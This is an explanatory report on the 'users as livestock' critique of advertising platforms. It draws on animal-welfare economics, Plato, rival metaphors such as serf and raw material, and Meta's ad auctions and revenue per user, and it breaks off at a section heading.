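# Users as livestock: how far attention and data platforms resemble animal husbandry

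## What does it mean to call users livestock?

Calling users livestock is a criticism of online services that earn their money from advertising and data, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Critics say the companies treat people as a farmer treats stock, raising their numbers and output and looking after their welfare only as far as that pays. In one well-known version, the historian Yuval Noah Harari likens people who produce data to dairy cows. Some people use the comparison simply as an insult, but it also contains factual claims about money, power and harm, and evidence can support some of these while counting against others.

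### Terms

In this report, a platform is an online service that shows people content chosen by software and earns mainly from advertising or data. Engagement is use as measured by time spent, visits, clicks, likes, comments and shares. Behavioural data are records of what users do, which companies use to predict and influence what those users do next. An hour on a platform produces both, because the company can show advertisements during that hour and record how the user spends it.

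Husbandry means feeding, sheltering, confining and breeding animals to take something from them. The keeper is the party that manages others for an output, whether a farmer, a platform or, in some forecasts, an AI system. The yield is what the keeper takes: milk or meat from animals, and attention and data from users.

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and researchers can measure it in several ways. They can ask about feelings, such as how cheerful or anxious a person was yesterday, or about life as a whole, usually with a score for life satisfaction. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the OECD's manual for national statistics offices, calls these affect and life evaluation, and adds eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. A further measure, rooted in philosophy, is what the person would choose on reflection. The Stanford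 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes desire theories, in which a life goes well if the person gets what they want, from hedonist theories, which count only pleasure and pain, and theories that list goods such as friendship.

The measures can give different results for the same evening. Someone may enjoy two hours of videos, rate their life the same as they did last month, and still wish they had gone to bed. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that many people use social media because other people do, even though they know they would be better off if everyone used it less. If that is right, heavy use is poor evidence that users are getting what they would choose.

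### The claim in five parts

Taken apart, the livestock comparison makes these claims:

1. The keeper takes an output. A dairy farmer sells milk to people who are not cows, and a platform company sells its users' attention to advertisers. Almost every business takes something from somebody, so this part proves little alone.
2. Use grows. The keeper works to raise the total yield and succeeds.
3. Wellbeing falls, or the keeper ignores it. These are different accusations. A keeper who cares nothing for welfare may still improve it, if the measures that raise yield happen to be good for the animal.
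4. The keeper reshapes the kept. Farmers have bred cattle and hens into animals quite unlike their ancestors. The matching charge is that platforms alter what people want, where a shop or a library would mostly serve wants that people brought with them.
5. The kept cannot leave or bargain. No cow can walk off the farm or ask for a share of the milk cheque.

One part can hold without the others. A beekeeper takes honey from animals that are free to fly away, so the first part fits and the fifth does not. The second and third parts in particular need separate tests. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note in *Executive summary* that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago, and that social media use has greatly increased over the same period. In other regions social media are just as prevalent, but the happiness of the young has not declined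 relative to that of adults, so we cannot infer a change in wellbeing from rising use.

"Growth" also means different things on a farm and on a platform. A farmer can produce more by keeping more animals or by getting more from each one. American dairy farmers did both in 2025. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Milk Production, Disposition, and Income 2025 Summary* (2026), the national herd grew by 153,000 to 9.50 million cows, and average milk per cow rose by 218 pounds to 24,390. A platform likewise grows both by adding accounts and by increasing the hours people spend on it.

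But a farm adds heads by breeding animals, while a platform adds them by signing up people who are already alive. The National Chicken Council's *Broiler Industry Key Facts*, from the American industry's trade body, puts 2025 production at almost 9.4 billion broilers (chickens raised for meat), all hatched to be sold. A platform that has signed up nearly everyone can grow only by getting more hours from its users. The difference also matters for judging harm, because a given broiler would not have existed without the poultry industry, whereas a user without the platform would have spent the time in some other way. Researchers can therefore compare the user's life with and without the platform.

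### McInerney's curve

The critics' central charge is that keepers care for welfare only so far as it pays. Agricultural economists have studied this problem on farms for decades. Their standard tool is a diagram by John McInerney, an economist at the University of Exeter, who presented it in a lecture to New Zealand animal scientists (McInerney 2002). It plots an animal's welfare on the vertical axis against its productivity, which represents the human interest, on the horizontal axis. As productivity increases, welfare first rises and then falls. Five points are marked on the curve.

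Point A is the wild state, in which nobody tries to exploit the animal. Its welfare there is not necessarily high, since wild animals starve, get sick and are killed by predators. The line climbs from A to B, the point of best welfare. Welfare and output both rise on this stretch because a farmer who feeds and shelters an animal, treats its diseases and keeps predators away makes it better off and also gets more out of it.

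Past B, welfare falls as yield rises. The easy gains from food and shelter are used up, so to get more yield the farmer has to manipulate the animal's life in ways that do nothing for it, through closer confinement or through breeding that directs more of the body's resources into the product. Selecting dairy cows for milk, for example, has brought more lameness, shorter lives and lower fertility. The line falls towards C, where the stress is so great that the animal cannot survive and the system collapses, economically as well as biologically. McInerney reports that many people already thought some systems were close to C, citing ascites (fluid in the abdomen) in broilers and persistent udder infections, lameness and infertility in high-yielding cows.

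Two further points, D and E, reflect human decisions. D is the legal minimum, below which society calls the treatment cruelty and forbids it. E is the balance most farmers and consumers would choose, somewhere between B and D, where slightly cheaper food no longer makes up for people's discomfort about how the animal lives. Consumers who are poor, or who neither know nor care about farming, would pull production down to D, while a strongly principled minority would pay to have it at B. McInerney expects E to move gradually back towards B as societies grow richer and better informed. The animals have no say in where E lies. McInerney says bluntly that farmers castrate animals, confine them, set their diet and pick their mates, and that human preferences prevail when they conflict with the animals' own.

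McInerney calls B, the point where the animals do best, economically unstable. A farmer who stays there while the neighbours move past it has higher costs per litre or per kilo but must match their prices. Each farmer looks for a small advantage, the others copy it, and the price falls, so most of the gain goes to people who buy food. McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, adds that welfare is a "free good" in the sense that farmers pay for feed and buildings but not for the cow's discomfort, and people tend to overuse what costs them nothing. If no one valued welfare, the rational choice would be to farm as close to C as was prudent.

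The results of this process were already large when McInerney gave the lecture. The average cow gave twice as much milk as in our grandfathers' day, a typical broiler reached 2 kg in 40 days instead of 70, and a pig reached bacon weight on 20 per cent less feed. "Nobody planned it this way," he remarks. This matters for the comparison with platforms because competition and an unpriced cost are enough to produce the livestock pattern without malice.

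Because the line bends, each further gain in yield past B reduces welfare by more than the last, so the first steps back from an intensive system should improve welfare a good deal for a small loss of output. Food prices would also rise only slightly, because farm costs make up on average about a quarter of what people pay for food. McInerney reckons that a 10 per cent rise in production costs would add about 2.5 per cent to shop prices.

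### How far to trust it

McInerney offers the curve as a conceptual framework. He did not derive it from measurements, and nobody has since managed to fit it to data. Harvey and Hubbard (2013), who build on the curve in *Reconsidering the political economy of farm animal welfare*, explain that although economists routinely estimate such curves for farm output, they have no commonly accepted measure of animal welfare and few records that cover welfare and productivity together.

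Long records of a single indicator do exist. The National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present* lists market weight, age and mortality for American broilers:

| Year | Age at market (days) | Live weight (pounds) | Died before market (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 112 | 2.50 | 18 |
| 1970 | 56 | 3.62 | 5 |
| 2013 | 47 | 5.92 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 47.4 | 6.57 | 5.93 |

For most of a century the birds grew faster and fewer of them died, and since 2013 weight and deaths have risen together. We would expect the first trend before B and the second after it, but mortality is weak evidence and cannot establish where B is. The table gives no causes of death, and a bird that is lame for its last two weeks counts as a survivor. McInerney also thought in 2002, when mortality was still falling, that most people would already place housed broilers near the bottom of the curve.

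As his phrase "most people would" suggests, the curve has a deeper limit, because its vertical axis shows animal welfare as people perceive it. McInerney argues that we do not know what the animal thinks, and that farmers, shoppers and legislators act on their own impressions, whether those come from science or cartoons. He concludes that animal welfare is functionally a component of human welfare. The curve is therefore a fair guide to what people will tolerate, but we can learn little from it about what a hen experiences.

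Marian Stamp Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, defines an animal's welfare as good if the animal is healthy and has what it wants. Researchers can examine both, and they can find out what animals want by letting them choose. Popular impressions can mislead by this standard, since free-range hens face predators and cold, wet winters that shoppers seldom picture. The welfare of human users is easier to assess because people can report their feelings and satisfaction. Surveys and experiments can therefore measure for users what economists have to guess at for chickens.

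### The objection that good welfare pays

Dawkins also makes the best-developed case against reading the curve as a law that welfare and profit conflict. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* (Dawkins, 2016) lists seven ways good welfare earns or saves farmers money: fewer deaths, better health, better product quality, more resistance to disease and so less medication, less risk of infections that pass to people, more satisfied staff and a better company reputation, and higher prices from customers. For example, sheep treated for footrot are in better condition and have more lambs, which grow better. Straw bedding for dairy cows reduces foot disorders and has proved cost-effective. Chickens with ulcerated feet fetch less in the lucrative Far Eastern market for chicken "paws".

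Some of the seven are weaker than others. Dawkins describes the link between low stress and disease resistance as more speculative, and notes that shoppers who say in surveys that they will pay extra for cage-free eggs often buy the cheapest ones. She also concedes that many improvements cost money and are unlikely to happen without laws or incentives. Giving animals more room is the clearest example and one of the most expensive for producers.

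A worked example in *Animal Welfare Economics*, by the agricultural economists Lusk and Norwood (2011), shows why room is the sticking point. They accept nearly all of the farmers' argument. In their imaginary egg barn, welfare and eggs per hen have a correlation of 0.99. The barn has 50 million square inches of floor, an egg sells for 10 cents and a hen costs a dollar a year. The farmer decides only how many hens to put in. The numbers are illustrative, and the welfare percentages and the first row's egg counts below are calculated from the paper's formulas.

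| Farmer aims for | Hens | Space per hen (sq in) | Eggs per hen | Eggs per barn | Welfare (% of best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best welfare | 298,000 | 170 | 345 | 103 million | 100 |
| Most eggs per hen | 333,000 | 150 | 350 | 116.5 million | 99 |
| Most profit | 1.97 million | 25 | 108 | 212.8 million | 28 |

A farmer who wanted the most from each hen would treat her almost perfectly, but the farmer's income depends on the barn's total output. In the example, a hen with S square inches lays 4.667S − 0.01556S² eggs a year. Each square inch of floor therefore yields 4.667 − 0.01556S eggs, which rises as S falls. Crowding always adds to the barn's total, however miserable and unproductive the individual hen becomes, and only the dollar that each extra bird costs limits it. Lusk and Norwood say that real barns need not be nearly this extreme. The incentive remains wherever space, feed,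 labour or medicine costs money, because it pays to supply less than any single animal would prefer.

Harvey and Hubbard offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They treat McInerney's line as a frontier showing the best combinations of welfare and output that current knowledge allows. Many farms lie inside it because of poor management or old equipment, and they can improve both welfare and output at once. Dawkins draws her examples from these farms. Competition moves farms towards the frontier, where a farmer can add welfare only by giving up output. New breeds and technology can push the frontier outwards. Dawkins puts much of her hope in such advances, including cameras that detect signs of illness from a flock's movement. McInerney also wants to move the frontier, but thinks this is far harder than anything livestock science has yet achieved.

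So the objection refutes the crude version of the charge, in which every gain for the keeper is a loss for the animal, but not the more careful version, in which a keeper who follows profit improves welfare only while doing so is profitable, and so stops sooner than the animal would. Lusk and Norwood accept that many producers care passionately about their animals. But they argue that a farmer in a competitive market can act on that feeling only at a cost, and for most improvements economists still know little about how large that cost is.

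## Where does the comparison come from, and what are its rivals?

### The shepherd in Plato

The comparison is far older than the internet. In Book I of Plato's *The Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who holds that justice is whatever serves the stronger party. Socrates replies that each craft exists because something has needs it cannot meet by itself. People developed medicine, for example, because bodies fall ill. A doctor, acting strictly as a doctor, therefore looks to the patient's good, and a ship's captain to the good of the sailors. Ruling is also a craft, he argues, so a true ruler looks to the good of the ruled.

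Thrasymachus replies that Socrates cannot tell the shepherd from the sheep. He says shepherds and cowherds fatten their animals for their own good or their master's, and rulers think of their subjects in the same way. LibreTexts' *The Good Shepherd* explains that, on this view, an intelligent ruler still keeps the peace, organises religious festivals and manages the economy, because that is how he gets the most out of his people. If so, good treatment is weak evidence about whose interest the keeper serves, because a selfish keeper would also provide it on the rising part of McInerney's curve.

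Socrates then separates two crafts that one person may practise. Medicine produces health, and the art of earning pay produces pay. A doctor who works for nothing still heals the patient, so healing and earning must be different activities. Likewise, the shepherd, as a shepherd, cares only for the good of the flock. When he thinks about eating or selling the sheep, he is acting as a diner or a trader. Socrates adds that people refuse public office unless they get money or honour for it, or fear being governed by someone worse. If ruling in itself benefited the ruler, nobody would need these inducements.

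The distinction is sound, but it does not refute Thrasymachus. Keeping sheep healthy and selling them are different skills, but the same man often has both and must decide which comes first when they conflict. Medicine also supports Socrates' case better than shepherding does, because a patient can usually choose the doctor, while the owner of the sheep chooses the shepherd. A platform company contains the same two crafts. Engineers who make videos load faster and moderators who remove threats benefit users directly, while the advertising staff bring in the money. Critics and defenders of platforms can agree on this and still disagree about who prevails when the moderators and the advertising staff want different things.

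### From viewers to products

The modern version of the comparison began with television and described viewers as goods rather than animals. In 1973 the artists Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman made *Television Delivers People*, a seven-minute film of scrolling text set to bland background music. In the opening, reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, they write that commercial television's product is the audience and that broadcasters deliver 20 million people a minute to advertisers. The viewer, they write, "pays for the privilege of having himself sold." Their target was the political power of the corporations behind broadcasting, which they accused of indoctrinating the public in materialism.

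Media scholars made the point more drily. Bryan Alexander, who has written about the history of the idea, found it in Danilo Yanich's 2004 study of crime coverage on local television news. Yanich argued that producers make newscasts to deliver an audience to advertisers, so the product is the audience, not the newscast, and the customers are the advertisers.

The best-known wording came from a quarrel over the August 2010 redesign of Digg, a website where people posted links to news stories and voted on them. According to the discussion in Downes.ca's *User-driven discontent* (2010), publishers such as CNN got accounts that submitted their stories automatically, while ordinary users' submissions disappeared from the public queue. Many users were furious. On 26 August, Andrew Lewis, who posted on the forum MetaFilter as blue_beetle, wrote that if you are not paying, you are "not the customer;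 you're the product being sold". Popik reproduces the comment in *If you're not paying for it, you are the product*.

In that setting, Lewis was explaining why a company might ignore the people who used its site. In *Tim Cook quotes Blue Beetle* (2014), a thread begun by the user empath, he pointed out that his remark had been about Digg. Another member of the thread quoted an earlier post in which Lewis called the sentiment common on the forum and took credit only for the order of the words. By 2014 Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, was using the line to contrast his company with free online services.

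Derek Powazek, who had worked for web companies and magazines for about twenty years, criticized the slogan in *I'm Not The Product, But I Play One On The Internet*. He pointed out that advertising had paid for free media long before the web, and that when he drove a Volkswagen full of free student newspapers, the product was plainly the newspaper. He also rejected the idea that people who pay nothing have no right to complain, and said they can delete their accounts and tell the company why.

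His main objection was that the choice between product and customer is false. At *JPG Magazine*, where he worked, some members used the website for free, others bought the printed magazine, and some were paid for photographs that the magazine printed. The magazine also sold advertisements. He had not found that paying brought respect either. Tumblr, a free blogging service, fixed a problem for him in under an hour, while his internet provider, to which he paid more than $50 a month, kept him on hold and told him to wait until the fault fixed itself.

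Two service calls and one man's career are thin evidence for Powazek's wider claim that payment and good treatment are unrelated. The Markup's *When You Pay for the Product but Still Are the Product* (2022) reports something similar, though, giving internet and wireless companies as classic examples of businesses that charge customers a good deal and also make money from their data. None of this refutes what Lewis wrote. Even if every free user is a product, a paying user may be one too, as marcH (2025) explains in *If it's free, you really are the product*, a reader's comment on a technology news site. Powazek's examples do count against people who take the slogan as advice to pay. The writer Cory Doctorow, to whom marcH was replying, dislikes the slogan for the related reason that it makes surveillance look like the fault of users who would not pay.

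Another objection is to the word "product". Ramez Naam, in *Actually*, argues that users can stop using a service, switch to a competitor or use it less, none of which a product can do to the company that makes it. A reader of Alexander's blog makes the same point with boycotts. How much this freedom matters depends on the alternatives. Sandra Braman, in her introduction to Jørgensen (2019), *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms*, says that by the turn of the century the contracts of internet providers and platforms were already converging on terms bad for human rights, so a user who objected to one had effectively nowhere else to go.

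### Hogs, pigs and cows

Lewis's remark treats users as a product, and a product such as a tin of beans has no welfare and isn't fed. Writers who replaced the product with an animal added the idea that a farmer provides food and shelter, which the animal may be quite pleased with.

One such version is older than Lewis's comment. On 14 February 2010, days after Google launched its social network Buzz and drew privacy complaints, Don Marti (2010) published a short satire about blogging hogs. The hogs are upset about the privacy policy of "Hormel Buzzsaw", Hormel being an American meat company. Their mistake is to think of themselves as customers when "the hog is an ingredient." Marti thinks people should behave differently from the hogs, because hogs cannot choose who eats them but people can choose which companies to tell about themselves. He describes money, skill and privacy as three currencies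 for paying for online services, and suggests that a person who does not want to spend privacy can learn to run the software instead.

The pigs that most people have seen come from *Geek and Poke*, a cartoon series by Oliver Widder, whose work also appears in *The Latest from Facebook*. Two pigs stand in a barn, delighted that they pay nothing for it. Widder was mocking the belief that users give up nothing for a free service, and the joke depends on the reader knowing that the pigs are being raised for slaughter. Someone else combined the drawing with Lewis's sentence to make a poster about Facebook. Popik shows that the poster was circulating by September 2011 without Lewis's name on it. Consumerist's *How "Free" Really Works Online* used it to compare the users then protesting about Facebook's new design to pigs complaining that their barn had got a coat of paint and a rope swing.

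The pig in the poster is a poor match for a user. A farmer makes most of the money from a pig by killing it, whereas a platform earns money from the same user repeatedly and gets nothing more once that user dies or leaves. Digg found this out, according to Creative Bloq, whose writer calls its users "computerised cows in your online abattoir" and says they leave once they notice how they are being treated. If enough users leave, the business collapses.

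Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, compares users to dairy cows, which fit better because farmers milk them repeatedly. He argues that Google, Facebook and their Chinese counterparts capture attention with free services and resell it to advertisers, but that their true business is gathering data, which he says, without giving a figure, are worth more than any advertising revenue. Breeders have produced docile cows that give enormous amounts of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors. Similarly, he writes, "we are now creating tame humans" who produce enormous amounts of data and hardly develop their potential.

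The pigs in the cartoon are going to die, whereas Harari's cow may be perfectly comfortable but has lost a set of abilities. A hedonist about wellbeing might see nothing wrong with a contented cow or a contented user, so Harari's complaint depends on the view that curiosity and resourcefulness matter for their own sake or protect people from something worse. He has such a danger in mind. His essay is mainly about dictatorship, and he fears that whoever holds enough data will be able to manipulate the feelings of people who have handed over their decisions to software. He describes the taming of people as a "risk" and does not measure whether platforms are in fact doing it.

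The comparison also appears in an argument against ethical veganism, which is that people troubled by factory farming should first address the domestication of humans. According to this argument, breeders have selected farm animals that tolerate their conditions, but humans increasingly say they are unhappy with theirs. In many places they also have too few children to replace themselves, like wild animals that fail to breed in captivity. Another premise is that only humans can do anything about the problem, for themselves or for any other species. "Domestication" here refers to modern society as a whole, and no particular company is the farmer.

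This argument has weak points on both the animal and the human side. Its critics reply that farm animals do not tolerate their conditions well, since laying hens are chronically frustrated and many meat chickens are in disabling pain. Falling human birth rates could suggest captivity, but they do not support the idea that a keeper is successfully raising human numbers, because a farmer whose animals stopped breeding would be failing at husbandry.

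### Worker, raw material, serf, deposit

Other critics agree that platforms take something valuable from users but reject the farm as a description of how they do it. The oldest rival comparison treats the user as a worker. The Canadian political economist Dallas Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, complained that Marxists wrote about the ideas the media spread but overlooked the product the media sell, which he said was audiences. Advertisers buy the attention of people of a known age, sex, income and place of residence, and ratings firms such as A.C. Nielsen check that advertisers get the audiences they paid for. Smythe called the programmes a "free lunch", like the snacks that saloons once put out to bring in drinkers. They hold the audience's attention and make it receptive to the advertisements.

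Smythe's distinctive claim is that this audience is working. Its job is to learn to buy particular brands and to spend its income accordingly, which completes the marketing that the manufacturer began. At the same time, viewers renew their ability to work by resting and preparing for the next day's paid job. The media sell viewers' time and give them none of the money. By Smythe's account, audience members in Canada in 1975 also directly bore about three times as much of the costs as broadcasters and cable operators combined.

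Smythe counts all waking time of most people under capitalism as work. If cooking dinner, watching a comedy and driving a lorry are all work, calling television viewing work doesn't explain what is special about it. But Smythe avoids the mistake of thinking that media companies simply program people, which the livestock comparison encourages. He notes that workers respond to other conditions in their lives and sometimes disappoint the advertisers.

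A later group of economists applied the idea to a more definite product, users' data. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues observe that technology companies treat data as a free by-product of consumption, although people's posts, translations and labelled photographs help to train machine-learning systems. A few large companies collect most of these data and have the power to pay nothing for them. The economists think this is unfair, and also inefficient because people who earn nothing from their data have little reason to supply good data. Tagging a photograph is easier to recognise as work than watching television, but much of what platforms record, such as how long someone pauses on a video, involves no effort that people would ordinarily call work.

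In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, describes human experience as raw material, and rejects both "worker" and "product" as names for the user. By her account, Google first used search records to improve its search engine, then found in the early 2000s that the records it did not need for this could predict which advertisements people would click. She calls these leftover records behavioural surplus. Companies process them into predictions and sell those to other businesses, so the advertiser is buying a forecast about the user. Companies also have a reason to nudge behaviour in the predicted direction, because this makes their forecasts more reliable. Her chapter in Jørgensen's collection is titled "We Make Them Dance", which refers to this nudging.

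Zuboff's own animal comparison is to poaching. "You are not the product; you are the abandoned carcass," she writes, after recalling the slaughter of elephants for ivory. A poacher never feeds the elephant or cares whether it is healthy. The comparison fits companies that collect data about people who have no account with them and receive no service in return. It fits platforms less well, because they put enormous effort into bringing the same people back every day.

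Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former finance minister of Greece, calls users serfs. A medieval serf worked the lord's land and handed over part of the harvest. In *Technofeudalism* (2023), Varoufakis argues that people who post, review and click do unpaid work that improves the platforms' software, which he calls cloud capital. In his account, the owners then use this software to direct what people see and buy. Businesses that sell through Amazon or Apple's app store resemble vassals, because they must pay the owner for access to customers. He concludes that platforms have replaced markets, and rent has replaced profit, to such an extent that the system is no longer capitalism.

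Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, had already attacked earlier statements of this thesis in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argues that capitalists have always used seizure and political power alongside wage labour, so finding these at Google or Amazon does not show that capitalism has ended. The big technology companies also compete with one another and invest huge sums in research and equipment, unlike idle landlords. Morozov's dispute is largely about the name of the system, but the name matters politically because people who blame feudalism may conclude that a return to normal capitalism would solve the problem, when he thinks normal capitalism is the problem. The serf comparison survives in a narrower form, as a description of people and small businesses that depend on an owner whose rules they cannot negotiate.

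The newest rival treats attention as oil. The Princeton historian D. Graham Burnett, the filmmaker Alyssa Loh and the organiser Peter Schmidt describe "human fracking" in an essay that Frank Landymore discusses in *Tech Corporations Engaging in "Human Fracking"*. Frackers pump liquid into rock at high pressure to force out a little oil. Platforms, in this account, pump addictive and disruptive material at people to force out attention that they can sell. The essay also describes a land grab in which companies treat human consciousness as unowned territory. The image conveys pressure and damage well, but it leaves out that people open these apps partly because they find friends, news or amusement there.

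### Different wrongs, different remedies

The comparison a critic chooses affects what they ask for. The table lists the remedies these authors propose and the wrong each is meant to correct.

| Picture | Who is wronged | How | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock (Harari) | Users, and citizens generally | Companies make people tame and productive, and gain power over them | Regulate who owns data and stop a few hands from holding most of them |
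| Worker (Smythe) | Audiences | Media companies sell their time | Replace capitalism with socialism |
| Worker (data as labour) | People who supply useful data | A few powerful buyers pay nothing | Payment, with unions to bargain over it |
| Raw material (Zuboff) | Anyone whose behaviour companies record | Companies take experience without real consent and steer behaviour | Outlaw the trade in predictions of behaviour |
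| Serf (Varoufakis) | Users and dependent businesses | Owners take unpaid work and charge rent | Common ownership of cloud capital |
| Drilled deposit (Burnett and colleagues) | Everyone whose attention is for sale | Companies force attention out and do damage on the way | A political movement for attention, modelled on environmentalism |

Some of these remedies conflict. Paying people for their data encourages them to produce more of it, which makes things worse if the wrong is the recording itself rather than the lack of payment. Zuboff has compared data ownership schemes to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work instead of abolishing child labour. Payment would also do little about Sunstein's problem, since people who already wish everyone used social media less would earn money by using it more.

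Harari's remedy, data ownership, follows only loosely from his comparison. A cow that legally owned her milk could perhaps demand better hay, but she would still be the animal that breeders had made. Data ownership addresses how the yield is taken and users' bargaining power, but it does not directly address the taming. For that, he suggests that people spend as much money and time on developing human consciousness as on improving AI. He is also unsure who should own the data. Nationalisation would curb the companies, he says, but history gives little reason to trust overmighty governments.

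If the farm comparison is a guide to remedies, the models are what people have done for farm animals. They have passed laws against the worst treatment, paid extra for free-range eggs, or stopped eating animals. In every case someone else acts on the animal's behalf. The law could protect users in the same way, but the equivalent of the shopper is the advertiser, who buys the attention and seldom has to think about how the user lives. The rival comparisons leave more for the wronged to do themselves. Workers can form a union and strike, serfs can revolt, and residents can organise against a driller. This is why Powazek's complaint that calling people products makes them feel powerless matters in practice, and it applies even more strongly to calling them cows.

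The pictures also imply different things about care, so observing how platforms treat users can help us choose between them. A driller has no reason to keep the rock healthy and moves on when the well runs dry. A dairy farmer needs the same cow to give milk next month and will pay a vet if the treatment costs less than the lost milk. We would therefore expect a platform that treats users as livestock to spend money on their welfare when harm threatens to drive them away, while one that treats them as a deposit would do so only if the law required it. Both would behave differently if they could get the same output without the user. Harari also worries about this possibility, since he thinks it is "much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation."

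## What do platforms take from users, and how do they get more of it?

Critics prefer different comparisons, but all of them assume that users yield something worth taking. Advertisers buy users' attention a second or two at a time, and platforms use behavioural data to help decide which moments to sell to which advertisers.

### One advertising sale

Suppose a woman opens Instagram. Every few posts there is room for an advert, and advertisers have bid for that space in advance. Each has told the platform what kind of person it hopes to reach, what result it wants and how much it will pay for that result, so its staff don't have to do anything when she opens the app.

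The software then predicts how likely this particular woman is to produce each result and multiplies that chance by the bid. The answer is what the space is worth to the advertiser on average. Here is an invented auction with three bidders, first with the records the company holds on her and then without them:

| Advertiser | Bid | Chance, with records | Value of the space | Chance, without records | Value of the space |
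|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $30 per purchase | 0.05% | 1.5 cents | 0.02% | 0.6 cents |
| Mobile game | $1 per install | 1% | 1.0 cent | 0.5% | 0.5 cents |
| Bank | $80 per new account | 0.01% | 0.8 cents | 0.01% | 0.8 cents |

With the records, the shoe shop wins even though the bank offered far more per result, because this woman is five times as likely to buy shoes as to open an account. In a common auction design, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Here the shop pays 1.0 cent for the space, which works out to $20 per purchase instead of the $30 it offered. Platforms usually also rank adverts lower if people tend to hide or report them, since an annoyed user may close the app.

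The advert then has little time to work. *Blending in or standing out*, a study of how people look at sponsored posts in a mock Instagram feed, cites industry findings that people look at the average phone advert for less than 2.2 seconds. An average Instagram session lasts about 2 minutes 44 seconds. The platform records whether she taps the advert, hides it or scrolls past, and if she buys the shoes, the shop's website may report that too. The platform uses all of this in its next prediction, so even an advert she ignores yields data.

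In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that businesses pay for its advertising only when Meta achieves results for them. Susan Li, the finance chief, said that Meta had begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to assess adverts and a person's preferences together instead of scoring every possible advert separately. This changes how Meta predicts people's reactions to adverts, but it still sells those likely reactions to advertisers.

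### What the data add

The right-hand side of the table shows the platform's income from attention alone. Without records, the software has to treat the woman as an average user. The bank wins the auction and pays 0.6 cents, just enough to beat the shoe shop. Attention therefore accounts for 0.6 cents of the platform's income from this space, and data for the other 0.4.

More data can also lower the price. Suppose better records showed that the woman cared only about shoes, and the space was worth just 0.3 cents to the game and 0.4 cents to the bank. The shoe shop would still win, but it would pay 0.4 cents, less than the bank paid when the platform knew nothing. This matters less on a platform with millions of advertisers, because another shoe shop is usually bidding.

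In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many users refused. Facebook kept their attention and its records of what they did on its own apps, but it lost much of its information about what they did elsewhere, including whether an advert had led to a purchase. In February 2022 David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year, roughly 8 per cent of the $118 billion or so it had taken in during 2021.

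Meta was publicly fighting Apple's policy when it made that estimate, and had some reason to make the damage look large. But it lost only one kind of data, and the damage would surely have been greater if it had also lost its records of what people watch, like and click on its own apps. Li reported in July 2026 that newer models of users' behaviour, combined with better ranking of adverts, had raised clicks on Facebook adverts by 8.3 per cent and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7 per cent. Meta did not say how much of these gains came from richer records and how much from better software.

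Harari's claim that the data are worth more than any advertising revenue poorly describes platforms' present income. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 98 per cent. The rest does not appear to come from selling data, since Meta's other income in the previous quarter came mainly from paid messaging on WhatsApp, subscriptions, and glasses and headsets.

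The data earn money by making adverts work better, and in that role they cannot be worth more than the advertising revenue they help to produce. For Harari to be right, they would need some further use, such as training AI systems or gaining power over people. Meta, for example, has trained a large recommendation model on records of what people do with the posts and adverts it shows them, and says performance has improved predictably as the model grows. Today's accounts cannot rule out that such uses will one day be worth more than the adverts. For now, behavioural data resemble a dairy farmer's records of each cow more than a second kind of milk, because the records make the herd more productive but the farmer's income still comes from the milk.

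### Revenue per user

Meta's last four quarterly reports are enough for a rough estimate of what one user brings in. The table covers the fourth quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Daily users (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 59.893 | 3.58 |
| January to March 2026 | 56.311 | 3.56 |
| April to June 2026 | 60.801 | 3.60 |
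| July to September 2026 | 64.601 | 3.64 |
| Total revenue, average users | 241.606 | 3.595 |

Revenue of $241.606 billion from 3.595 billion daily users is about $67 per user per year, or 18 cents a day. Advertising accounts for between $65 and $66 of the $67. Subscriptions averaging $5.60 a month per user would bring in the same total, although the people most willing to pay are probably the ones advertisers value most.

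We have to assume how long people spend on the apps to calculate revenue per hour, because these reports give growth rates for time spent but no totals. Adults in rich countries told the survey firm GWI in late 2024 that they spent about 2 hours 20 minutes a day on all social platforms combined, according to the *Financial Times*. Meta's share must be smaller, so we use three possible values in the table.

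| Assumed time on Meta's apps per day | Hours per year | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 182.5 | 37 cents |
| 60 minutes | 365 | 18 cents |
| 90 minutes | 547.5 | 12 cents |

Under these assumptions, Meta earns between 12 and 37 cents from an hour of a person's attention. The number of users is uncertain, since Meta estimates it from account activity and one person may have several accounts. Occasional users also bring in some revenue, so the average across everyone who ever uses the apps is lower than $67.

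There are also large differences between countries behind the world average. An hour of a user's time in Ohio, for example, is worth more to Meta than an hour in Uttar Pradesh. Li told investors that average prices had risen less than they otherwise would have because many of the additional adverts appeared in regions and parts of the apps that earn less.

The difference between revenue and profit matters to the economists who want companies to pay people for their data. Meta's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 20 per cent of revenue. If Meta paid out all of its operating profit at that rate, each daily user would get about $13 a year. The quarter was unusual because it included a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Without the charge, the payment would be about $24. A union of users would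 therefore be bargaining for a small payment per member, even though the total would be enormous for the company.

### How the feed chooses

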